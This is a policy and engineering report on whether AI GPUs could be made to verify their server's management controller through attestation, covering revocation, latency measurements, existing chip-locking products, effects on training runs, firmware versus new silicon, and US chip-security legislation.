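If the GPU could run indefinitely without an update, it might never receive the revocation. With three-month licences tied to the latest revocation list, it would receive it within three months of the regulator adding the key. If the manufacturer first kept the flaw secret for four months, as AMD did, the GPU might accept the stolen key for seven months after the manufacturer learned of the flaw. The manufacturer could shorten this period by warning the regulator privately.

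The regulator must also decide what to revoke, because rejecting one firmware version does not help if the thief has the root secret. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that AMD's system had no way to limit the lifetime of these keys.

A flaw that affects every BMC of one model is even harder to handle, because the regulator cannot tell which owners have exploited it. Revoking the model would also stop honest owners' GPUs, but leaving it approved would let dishonest owners continue. If the attack required physical work on each BMC, pairing would make it safer to delay revocation, because each stolen key would release at most eight GPUs.

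### Whether the check has to be unbreakable

Supporters of hardware enforcement can reply that a peer check only has to make cheating expensive or easy to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes commercial, non-state and state adversaries, and argues that hardware should make tampering evident, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than impossible. Petrie and Aarne accept this for covert adversaries, but for overt ones they want hardware that disables itself.

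This reply is strongest for companies under domestic regulation, provided GPUs and BMCs are paired and the available attacks are physical. Suppose a company tampered with 5% of its 12,500 servers. Inspectors who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered server, if they could recognise the tampering. Few companies would take that risk, especially when any of the technicians involved might report them.

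The argument is much weaker if GPUs accept any approved peer. The company could steal a key from a BMC that it had never declared, so inspectors would find no broken seals in the data centre. They would have to find the program using the key. Software attacks cause the same problem even with pairing, because they need not leave physical marks. Inspectors could read each BMC's flash memory with their own equipment, but the company might already have copied the keys and restored the approved firmware.

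A state that cheats secretly has more specialists and more control over what inspectors see. Pairing and inspections could still limit how many GPUs it dared to modify and might delay a large violation long enough for other countries to respond.

A state that has openly abandoned an agreement would be limited only by the work an attack takes. That might be a few months for physical attacks on paired BMCs and much less for a software attack. The GPU would need a self-disabling enclosure to resist attack for longer.

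## What measurements and existing server locks show about cost and failure

A peer check would take time whenever a GPU ran it, and a failed check could stop an honest owner's work. Researchers have measured that time only in emulation. The best evidence about failures comes from processors and GPUs already on sale that withhold some function until a condition is met.

### How long the exchange takes

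Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, timed each SPDM message between a Linux driver and a simple emulated device. The driver was the requester, and mutual authentication was on. The requester signed with RSA-3072 and the responder with ECDSA P-384, the same combination as in NVIDIA's driver code. Both sides ran on one desktop computer with a 3.8-gigahertz processor. The researchers repeated each step 100 times, with these average results:

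| Step | Requester's time | Responder's time |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch and verify certificates | 17.4 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Key exchange | 13.5 ms | 10.1 ms |
| Signed measurements | 7.9 ms | 3.5 ms |
| Key exchange with a pre-shared key | 1.0 ms | 0.05 ms |

The requester spent the most time on certificates because it had to verify several signatures. In route B, the GPU would do that work. A heartbeat took the requester less than a millisecond.

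When the researchers also added SPDM to an emulated hard drive, Linux's average start time rose by 66 milliseconds, from 3.48 to 3.55 seconds. This agrees with the message timings but is weak evidence by itself, because they recorded only 15 start times, with a standard deviation of about a second.

More recently, De Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a peer check in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*. They modified UEFI firmware, the code that starts a computer before its operating system. In their emulated computer, the firmware authenticated every PCIe and USB device, including a graphics card, and each device authenticated the firmware in return. They had to add the mutual authentication functions because the open-source firmware they started from lacked them.

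In one experiment, a computer started 10,000 times with SPDM and 10,000 times without it. SPDM raised the average number of processor cycles per start by 8%, from 12.4 to 13.4 billion, and the number of instructions by 13%. At the processor's top speed of 3.2 gigahertz, the extra cycles take about 0.3 seconds. Individual starts varied by several billion cycles, but with so many runs the difference between the averages is reliable.

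When the researchers tampered with the expected certificate, every device failed authentication, including the storage drive, so the computer could not start. However, the firmware blocked the devices only by leaving them uninitialised, and an operating system could have initialised them later. In a peer check, the GPU itself would have to enforce a failed check.

#### From emulation to a real server

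Neither study used a real BMC, GPU or management connection. A BMC's processor is much slower than a desktop computer's, and emulated messages don't cross a slow wire, but a rough estimate can allow for both differences.

In route B, a BMC as fast as the desktop processor would take 13.6 milliseconds per GPU for the key exchange and measurements, or 0.11 seconds for eight GPUs. A BMC 100 times slower would take 11 seconds for all eight. If each GPU's check also required 10 kilobytes of messages, sending them over a shared connection at 100 kilobits per second would add at least 6.4 seconds. The GPUs' own processing would add more time, but they could do it in parallel.

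A delay of perhaps 20 seconds would hardly matter at boot. NVIDIA's *Fabric Manager User Guide* allows up to 12 minutes for one service to start in the server software described below.

Renewal should matter even less. Requesting new measurements took the requester 7.9 milliseconds, and even if it took 100 times longer, an hourly renewal would take less than a second. The GPU could also keep computing during the check if a separate processor, such as the GSP, ran it.

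Encrypting large amounts of data is much slower. When Alves and colleagues encrypted all the traffic to their emulated hard drive in software, its read speed in one test fell from 2.0 gigabytes per second to 28 megabytes per second. A peer check avoids this problem because its messages are short.

### Products that already withhold a function

#### AMD Platform Secure Boot

Platform Secure Boot ties an AMD server CPU to one manufacturer's firmware. AMD explained the process to ServeTheHome (2020), a server hardware review site. CPUs leave the factory unlocked. When one first starts on a motherboard that uses the feature, the system sets fuses in the CPU that bind it to the manufacturer's signing key. From then on, the CPU works only with motherboards whose firmware is signed with that key. The CPU's built-in security processor is the root of trust for this check.

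ServeTheHome came across the lock in 2018, when a CPU it had tried in a Dell server would no longer work in its other test systems. Lenovo later confirmed that it uses the lock in servers, according to the site's article *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs*. A second article, *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB*, describes reports that the lock had spread to desktop computers.

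Repairs are fairly easy because a locked CPU still works in another server from the same manufacturer. Resale is harder because recyclers often sell CPUs separately from their servers, and ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* points out that a buyer can't tell by looking whether a CPU is locked. Dell acknowledged the trade-off but considered reuse in other manufacturers' servers a rather limited case.

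GPUs with a peer check would have the same resale problem, though a regulator might welcome that. The Tom's Hardware article *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* describes the lock as a way to discourage theft, and a smuggled GPU would likewise be worth less if it needed an approved BMC.

There is no well-known simple way to remove the lock, since nobody can reset the fuses. But Buhren and Krachenfels took over the same security processor with a $42 fault-injection attack, so an attacker might be able to skip the check.

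A GPU could also ship unlocked and bind itself to the first BMC it was connected to. That would suit an owner who wanted protection from outsiders, but it would let a dishonest owner choose the BMC.

The server maker HPE told ServeTheHome that it puts the root of trust in its own BMC chip and leaves the CPU unlocked. This preserves the CPU's resale value, but an owner can avoid the BMC's rules by moving the CPU to another server. A peer check is meant to fix this weakness.

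#### Intel On Demand

Intel sold some fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server CPUs with certain features turned off, including accelerators for moving and compressing data. According to Intel, customers could activate these features with a one-time licence or pay according to use.

The Intel On Demand licence worked on only one CPU. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* tells administrators to read the CPU's identification number, obtain a matching key and upload it through the server's management controller, which only delivered the key, as it did with other licences.

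On Demand also used SPDM, but in the usual direction. Intel's documentation for the feature lists the server's root of trust as the requester and the CPU hardware as the responder. The CPU supported seven messages for negotiation, certificates, challenges and measurements. It could prove its identity but had no command for opening a session or checking the server.

The licences introduced some new failures. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand Troubleshooting* lists errors for a key with the wrong CPU number and for a CPU with too little storage left for another licence. In both cases the administrator has to contact Lenovo. A successful activation takes effect only after a power cycle. A GPU that stored pairing records or licences could also run out of space.

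Intel seems to have abandoned the product for commercial reasons. It archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative* reports that documentation disappeared too. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 CPUs lack the feature and suggests that this is because it was unpopular. There seems to be no publicly known bypass.

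One-time licences can keep working after the company stops issuing them. A GPU that depended on expiring licences or regular lists of approved firmware would eventually stop working if the company stopped issuing them, so a regulator would need a commitment to keep issuing them for as long as the GPUs were in use.

#### NVIDIA's fabric manager

The fabric manager is a program on the server's CPU that sets up the NVLink connections between GPUs. If it isn't running in an eight-GPU server, new programs that use the GPUs fail with a "system not ready" error, according to NVIDIA's guide (2019, updated several times since). Of the four products, the fabric manager comes closest to making a GPU depend on a working partner, but its purpose is to configure the hardware rather than restrict the owner.

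If the fabric manager stops on an H100 server, running jobs continue, but new ones fail unless the administrator has turned on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded. Even then, new jobs can start only until someone resets the GPU. On the older A100, administrators can choose whether running jobs stop too.

Letting existing jobs finish protects honest customers from a brief software failure, but a peer check that did this would leave the same gap as checking only at boot.

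When several customers share an H100 server, each customer's GPUs send special packets over NVLink to a fabric manager in a separate virtual machine. NVIDIA describes no step in which the GPU authenticates the fabric manager. An owner can also avoid the fabric manager requirement by using each GPU alone with its NVLink connections disabled, so there is little need to attack it.

The dependence causes trouble even without cryptography. In July 2026, the cloud company DigitalOcean still had a help page for customers whose eight-GPU servers could not start work, *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* A Red Hat bug report traces one failure to the fabric manager starting before its devices were ready. The workaround is to stop another NVIDIA service, start the fabric manager and then restart the stopped service.

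A BMC that starts slowly could cause the same kind of failure in a peer check, so the GPU should keep retrying for several minutes after power-on before it reports an error.

#### The mining limiter

In February 2021, NVIDIA introduced a limiter that halved the speed at which its GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in order to leave more cards for gamers. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* reports that NVIDIA told journalists the limiter was "not just a driver thing" and relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

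NVIDIA itself broke the limiter within weeks. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the company released a development driver, version 470.05, that did not include all of the limiter's code. The card accepted the driver because it had a genuine NVIDIA signature. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* reports tests in which one card's mining speed rose from 21.7 million to over 41 million calculations per second. Additional cards in the same computer stayed slow because some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

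NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that other websites already had copies. The driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it.

Mining software later got around the limiter on other cards without NVIDIA's help. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, one program reached about 70% of full mining speed, and another then reached full speed on an RTX 3080 Ti. Results on other cards were mixed.

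A similar mistake could defeat a peer check on every GPU of one model. If NVIDIA accidentally released signed GSP firmware without the check, owners could install it and refuse all later updates. NVIDIA could reduce this risk by signing development firmware with a key that GPUs on sale reject. Rollback protection would help only with GPUs that installed a newer version, so expiring licences tied to a minimum firmware version would be a better remedy. Requiring a regulator's signature as well as NVIDIA's on certain firmware would give someone else a chance to notice the missing check.

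### Why these products are imperfect precedents

None of the four products makes a chip request fresh, signed measurements from another device, and the owners' motives also differ.

| Product | What it checks | Owner's reason to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Secure Boot | A signature on the motherboard's firmware | To reuse or resell the CPU |
| Intel On Demand | A licence for one CPU | To avoid a fee |
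| Fabric manager | Whether software has set up the links | Almost none |
| Mining limiter | The driver, card firmware and type of work | About $5 a day in profit per card |

With Platform Secure Boot and On Demand, the chip checks the same firmware signature or licence each time, without a fresh challenge. These systems therefore provide no evidence about how often a fresh challenge would fail because of a busy connection, a missed heartbeat or an outdated list of approved firmware, or about whether owners would try to relay the challenges.

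Many customers also wanted Platform Secure Boot because it protected them from attackers, so its apparent success is weak evidence of how a lock would hold up against owners who want to escape a restriction. The mining limiter is better evidence, because thousands of people could make money by defeating it. But the limiter also had to distinguish mining from other work, which a peer check would not have to do.

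### What BMC restarts would do to a training run

No failure rates from a working peer check are available, so this report estimates the effect on honest owners. A cluster of 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each has 16,384 GPUs. If each server's BMC restarts once a year at a random time, the cluster averages about 5.6 restarts a day, or one every 4.3 hours.

Today, a BMC restart does not interrupt the GPUs. With a peer check, a restart that left one server restricted could stall the other 2,047 servers in a 16,384-GPU training run, because large runs are usually synchronous. The GPUs exchange results after every step, and none can continue until all have finished.

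Suppose also that:

- the GPUs stop as soon as they detect that the BMC is missing;
- the BMC takes 5 minutes to return;
- the training software then takes 10 minutes to reload its last saved copy, called a checkpoint;
- it saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, so an interruption destroys 15 minutes of work on average.

The run then loses 30 minutes at each restart. With no grace period, it loses about 2.8 hours a day, or 12% of its time. Over a year this adds up to 1,024 hours, nearly 43 days.

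The loss would be smaller if the GPUs kept their data in memory and resumed where they had stopped. Each restart would then take only 5 minutes, or 28 minutes a day in total. Slowing the GPUs to 5% of full speed instead of stopping them would save hardly any more time, because the whole cluster would still have to wait for the slow server.

With a one-hour grace period, none of these restarts would interrupt the run, since every BMC returns within 5 minutes. If 2% of the BMCs also failed permanently each year, there would be 41 such failures, or about one every nine days. The operator could use the grace period to save a checkpoint and prepare a spare server. If switching to the spare took 10 minutes, the run would lose about 7 hours a year.

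| | No grace period | One-hour grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BMC restarts that interrupt the run | 2,048 a year | None |
| Time lost to those restarts | 1,024 hours a year | None |
| Time lost to permanent BMC failures | At least 7 hours a year | About 7 hours a year |

These results depend heavily on how often BMCs restart. If operators installed a security update on each BMC every month, at random times, there would be 67 restarts a day, or one every 21 minutes. Without a grace period, another restart would usually interrupt the run before it could save its next checkpoint, so training would make very little progress. Operators would have to update all the BMCs together during a planned pause, or put off the updates.

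Using the network card as the peer would not avoid the problem, but it would add fewer new interruptions than using the BMC. A failed card would restrict only one GPU, but that is enough to stop a synchronous run, and the cluster has eight times as many cards as BMCs. However, a GPU that loses its network card already can't exchange data normally with other servers, while GPUs can currently keep running without the BMC.

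A grace period is much less useful when many BMCs fail the check for the same reason. If an operator updated all 2,048 BMCs before the GPUs had the new list of approved firmware, the whole cluster would stop an hour later. Updating one server first would reveal the problem while the other 2,047 were still working.

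## What a firmware update could add and what needs new silicon

NVIDIA could probably add a working peer check to its current GPUs through a firmware update. But the update alone could not make owners install it or stop a well-equipped owner from defeating the check. Both depend on fuses, wiring and permanent boot code, which an update cannot change.

The table rates each function for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. A signed update means new firmware from NVIDIA, a board change means added parts around the same chip, and new silicon means a redesigned chip. NVIDIA has not published such ratings, so these are inferences from how the GPUs start, attest and take commands.

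| Function | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Act as requester and verifier | Signed update | Only NVIDIA can sign the code |
| Store a trust anchor and fixed rules | Signed update | NVIDIA could change them in a later release |
| Remember the newest approved list | Unknown | Needs memory the owner cannot reset |
| Generate fresh random numbers | Available | An owner might interfere with the source |
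| Time the gap between checks | Signed update | The count is lost at a restart |
| Know the date | Unknown, perhaps a board change | No secure clock is documented |
| Reach the BMC through the driver | Signed update | The owner can relay the messages |
| Reach the BMC without the driver | Unknown with an eRoT, board change without one | Needs a separate connection |
| Withhold work | Signed update | One bug could affect every GPU |
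| Resist rollback | Unknown | Depends on boot code and fuses already in the chip |
| Pair with one peer | Signed update | Permanent pairing needs spare fuses |
| Detect a distant peer by timing | New silicon | Both devices need special circuits |

### Checking the peer

A GPU already does most of the cryptography that a verifier needs. It checks firmware signatures at startup and signs its own attestation reports with ECDSA P-384. NVIDIA's network cards use the same algorithm, and checking a signature takes the same kind of arithmetic as making one. A firmware update would need to add the requester's half of SPDM and the code for evaluating certificates and measurements. The GSP's firmware may already contain some of this, since NVIDIA's driver can present certificates to the GPU.

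NVIDIA could put the trust anchor and the fixed rules in the same signed firmware, where the owner cannot edit them. The FSP's configuration settings are less suitable. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each setting has an active value for the current boot and a persistent value, stored in a memory called InfoROM, for later boots. Each value is 16 bits long, which is enough for a "peer required" switch, but a 384-bit hash of a root certificate would fill 24 of them. The interface is also meant to let software change settings without new firmware, so NVIDIA would have to make a switch stored there impossible to turn off.

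The list of approved BMC firmware versions changes too often to be a fixed rule, so the GPU would need a lasting record of which list is newest. Spare fuses could hold that record, but NVIDIA has not published how many its GPUs have.

Generating random numbers is the easiest function to provide, because an H100 already supplies a nonce in every SPDM exchange. Counting clock cycles between checks is almost as easy, and losing the count at a restart would do no harm if the GPU always started in the restricted state.

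The GPU also needs the current date to reject expired certificates, and this is harder to get. A battery-backed clock would probably require a board change, and the owner could tamper with the clock. A regulator could instead sign the current date with a nonce from the GPU. In an isolated data centre, somebody would have to carry the nonce out and the signed date back in.

### Reaching the peer and withholding work

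After an update to the GSP firmware and the driver, the GSP could send its requests to the BMC through the driver. The eRoT might offer a route that avoids the driver, but it is not publicly known whether the eRoT could pass on messages from the GPU's own processors. A GPU board without an eRoT would need new wiring or an extra chip for such a route.

Withholding work should need only new GSP firmware, because the GSP already handles the commands that set up jobs and memory. It is less certain that a firmware update could add a refusal to boot, because the FSP starts from permanent code and NVIDIA could add the refusal only to the part of the FSP's firmware that it can update.

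Pairing by public key could also come in an update, though making it permanent would take spare fuses.

Updating the GPU is not enough, because its peer must also respond to attestation requests. NVIDIA's ConnectX cards and BlueField DPUs can already supply certificates and signed measurements in route B. A BMC without a protected key of its own would need a new root-of-trust chip. In a DGX B300, the BMC sits on a replaceable module, so an operator could make that change without touching the GPUs.

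### Why an update may not bind GPUs already in use

Only the vendor can sign a replacement for its firmware. Petrie and Aarne conclude that firmware changes would probably require substantial help from chip designers, but that some might not need the main designer because several companies make components for each accelerator. A regulator might get a new network card from another company, for example, but not a new GSP or FSP, because these are inside NVIDIA's chip. A government could order NVIDIA to write the update, but it could not sign its own unless NVIDIA handed over its signing key.

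Owners can also decline the update. The driver supplies the GSP firmware at every start, so an owner who had installed the new release could go back to the old one by restarting with an old driver package. The GPU would accept the old firmware's signature unless the chip had a record that a newer version existed.

#### Rollback fuses

Fuses can provide that record. Suppose a GPU has 32 version fuses, and NVIDIA has set three of them:

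1. Each firmware release includes a security version number, which NVIDIA's signature covers.
2. When the GPU starts, its boot code counts the set fuses and rejects any release with a number below three.
3. NVIDIA publishes release four, which contains the peer check. The GPU accepts it because four is higher than three.
4. The new firmware sets a fourth fuse.
5. At the next start, the GPU rejects release three, even though its signature is still valid.

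The second step works only if the permanent boot code in the FSP already compares the numbers, because an update can't add the comparison there. NVIDIA could add it to firmware that runs later, but the owner could then reinstall an older version without it. It is not publicly documented whether Hopper and Blackwell GPUs enforce a minimum version for GSP firmware in this way.

The fourth step happens only if the owner runs the new firmware at least once. Rollback fuses therefore stop owners from returning to older firmware, but don't make them install an update. An owner who read about the peer check before its release could keep every GPU on release three indefinitely.

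Setting a fuse also takes a higher voltage than the rest of the chip uses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that an attacker might disable the source of that voltage. The new firmware should therefore confirm that the fuse is set before it lets the GPU run at full speed.

Fuses also run out, and at four increments a year, 32 would last eight years. A vendor would probably save them for serious flaws, especially since each increment also prevents honest customers from returning to the old release if they find a bug in the new one.

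#### Pressure to update

Owners of older firmware may eventually want a new driver, because new CUDA versions and new GPU models often require one and old drivers stop receiving security patches. If every new driver came with GSP firmware that enforced the peer check, owners would have to accept the check or stay on an old driver.

That pressure would build slowly. A cluster that already runs its training software well can keep the same driver for a long time, and a large AI company could adapt newer software to the old driver. The pressure would disappear if NVIDIA kept publishing a version without the check for customers in some countries, since others could copy it. After NVIDIA withdrew the driver that broke the mining limiter, copies of that driver stayed online.

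A regulator could press companies to install the update by asking for attestation reports, which an H100 can already sign and which identify its firmware. A company that had not installed the update could not produce the right report for its declared GPUs. The regulator would need to ask at unpredictable times, because a company might load the new firmware for the report and then go back to the old firmware. These checks would make refusing to update a detectable offence, but they would not stop the GPUs from running.

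NVIDIA has far more control over GPUs it has not yet sold, because it could install the new firmware and set the version fuse before shipping them. If the existing boot code enforces a minimum version, NVIDIA could make the peer check compulsory on these GPUs without redesigning the chip.

### What a new chip could add

A redesigned chip could fix the main weaknesses of a firmware check. It could have a separate processor for the check, a dedicated connection to the BMC, version limits in permanent code, more fuses, and circuits that detect fault injection. It could also include the timing circuits needed to detect a distant network card.

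Two open projects already cover parts of this work. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design, mostly covers the responder's side of attestation. The OpenPRoT firmware covers more of the requester's side and requires certificates, challenges and fresh signed measurements.

Neither is a finished peer check. OpenPRoT makes key exchange and encapsulated requests optional and leaves heartbeats to the company that builds the product. The designers would have to choose these features and write the rules for approving a peer. They would also have to connect the verifier's decision to the circuits that run the GPU's work. How they do this depends on each GPU's internal design.

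OpenPRoT could also have compatibility problems with the peers on sale. Its requester supports SPDM 1.2 and later by default, whereas NVIDIA lists SPDM 1.1 for its network cards. The only hash function OpenPRoT requires in hardware is SHA3-384, while NVIDIA's cards use SHA-384. A manufacturer could solve both problems because OpenPRoT allows other SPDM versions and hash functions, but two devices that met only the minimum requirements would fail to negotiate.

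An open design would make the check easier to inspect. Petrie and Aarne point out that auditors may struggle to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does, and suggest giving the security processor its own block with a published design. Auditors would still need evidence that the factory followed the published design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging their circuits.

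#### The area that off-switch blocks would take

The thousands of blocks in Petrie's off-switch design would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking ECDSA signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which is 36,000 transistors at four per gate. A simple random number generator can take about 70 transistors. Petrie allows up to 40,000 transistors for each block, so on an H100, which has 80 billion:

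10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough for each block. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuits to hide their power use and detect voltage changes, and these blocks would need the same protection. Even if each block were ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take 5% of the chip's transistors, and 1,000 would take 0.5%. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers might accept a 5% rise in costs to satisfy regulations. The GPU chip is only part of the cost of a data centre, so the total cost would probably rise by less than 5%.

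Neither the owner nor NVIDIA could replace the regulator's public key in these blocks, but the regulator couldn't either, even if someone stole the matching private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a theft.

### How long replacement would take

Petrie and Aarne's estimate that built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips is uncertain. It includes one to four years to redesign the chips, which they call a rough estimate because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. They cite sources that put a major change at about three years. The estimate also includes the 2.7 to 3.9 years that older chips would stay useful, a range from an investigation by the research institute Epoch AI.

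The timeline begins when the manufacturer starts active work. If NVIDIA and its competitors began in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between about September 2030 and late 2034. Epoch AI's figure also assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent rate. If growth slowed, the older chips would make up a larger share of the total and stay useful for longer. Even after being displaced, they could still run existing models or train smaller ones.

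Ansari cites a similar estimate from earlier work by Aarne and others, with 18 months to four years for development and then four years for widespread use, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Under both estimates, full replacement could take about eight years, but the two are not independent because Aarne worked on both.

Ansari also rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. A peer check is not among them, but some are close:

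| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Attestation with licences, built on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation with licences that can resist states | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |

A mechanism is "near-term" if engineers could build it without new fundamental research, and it "requires R&D" if it seems possible but has no working prototype. A peer check in GSP firmware would probably be near-term, and one that could withstand an attack by a state would require R&D.

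### Whether NVIDIA would ship it

NVIDIA has opposed mandatory controls in its chips. In August 2025 it published a statement against kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company's argument that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", only vulnerabilities that need fixing.

A GPU can check the BMC in its own server without secrecy or outside commands, and NVIDIA could publish the rules for the check so that customers can inspect them. But NVIDIA's objection would apply if a regulator could revoke the BMC's approval, because revocation would stop the GPUs. An attacker who stole the regulator's key could also stop them.

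A few months later, NVIDIA showed it was willing to build something milder. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes software that customers could choose to install, which uses the GPU's confidential computing features to indicate which country a chip is in. The same month, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could also indicate the country. The company would not say whether this could prevent smuggling.

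NVIDIA may be more confident about the technology in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored a chip-tracking bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had said they could meet the bill's requirements (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Foster said the company never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

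Even if Foster's account is right, it is about tracking GPUs, not preventing them from working. Foster has also sought to stop AI chips from starting unless they have a licence under US export controls, which Reuters reported would be more complex than verifying their location.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, is meant to stop exported AI chips from reaching China and other restricted destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In July, senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill along with two other chip bills, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Jim Banks's office. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in mid-November and expected to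 release the final text in December.

The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would not require a peer check. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, but disclaims legal expertise. Within a year of the act becoming law, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and even periodic inspections could qualify. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, using techniques feasible when the act became law.

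A peer check would be a poor way to meet this requirement. It could detect that a smuggler had removed the GPU tray from its server, but a whole server sent to another country would still contain its approved BMC and would pass. The BMC would also have to verify its own location.

A peer check would fit more easily into the act's second stage. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then require them within another two. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill's assessment would cover ways to prevent tampering and verify what work a chip is doing. If the House committee's version became law in December 2026 and the department took the full four years, the stronger requirements would take effect in December 2030. They would apply to chips exported after that, so GPUs already abroad could keep working without them.

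Some policy experts fear that location checks will lead to this. Export Compliance Daily reported their concern that tracking would worry customers about privacy and lead to more intrusive controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, replies that location verification can protect privacy. It also argues that American companies could export more chips, because officials could approve sales they would otherwise block for fear of smuggling. That argument is weaker for a peer check, since a foreign customer has more to lose from a chip that can stop working than from one that reports its country.

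### Chinese objections

Chinese officials summoned NVIDIA over the US tracking proposal in the summer of 2025. Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Urges US Lawmakers to Drop Absurd Chip-Tracking Mandates amid Chinese Scrutiny* reports that the company issued a statement soon after, in English and Chinese. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches and warned that requiring them would damage trust in American technology.

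China would have an even stronger reason to object to a peer check with an American trust anchor, because the United States could decide which BMCs Chinese GPUs accepted. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this kind of leverage. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and cannot switch the sites off.

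A treaty could require both the American and Chinese governments to sign each new policy. Neither could then stop the other's GPUs by changing the policy on its own, but either could block a security patch for an approved BMC by refusing to sign. Ansari notes that proposals to share this kind of authority still lack a detailed design.

### Rohlf's criticism and the reply

The security engineer Rohlf (2024) argues that hardware controls on AI chips would have to be almost perfect to remain useful for long, because the adversary owns the chips, can study the firmware for flaws, and might not install patches. Rohlf accepts that the security processor in Apple's iPhone has largely held up against attack, but expects a state to spend far more on defeating an export control than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

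Rohlf argues that the cost of an attack should ideally rise in proportion to the number of chips attacked. A memory error that lets an attacker run code on every chip would be very cheap to exploit, but extracting a different key from each chip with special equipment could be expensive.

Supporters largely accept this test but think hardware can pass it. Petrie's design has thousands of blocks, so the defender can tolerate some failures. Ansari considers it enough if tampering costs companies more than compliance and leaves evidence when a state does it.

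This reply works better for new silicon than for a firmware update. A single bug in the GSP's firmware could release every GPU of that model, which is the cheap attack Rohlf describes. Petrie's blocks could also share a design flaw, but using several designs in each chip would limit the damage.

Rohlf also argues that controls are useless unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has them, because an adversary will use the others. That claim is too strong if a rule is only meant to make large-scale training slower or more expensive, since a shortage of unrestricted GPUs would still limit the size of training runs. But the availability of other GPUs is a serious problem for a peer check that only NVIDIA adopts. A Chinese developer could use older NVIDIA GPUs or buy Chinese chips, and an American rule that made NVIDIA's exports less attractive would give Chinese manufacturers more customers.
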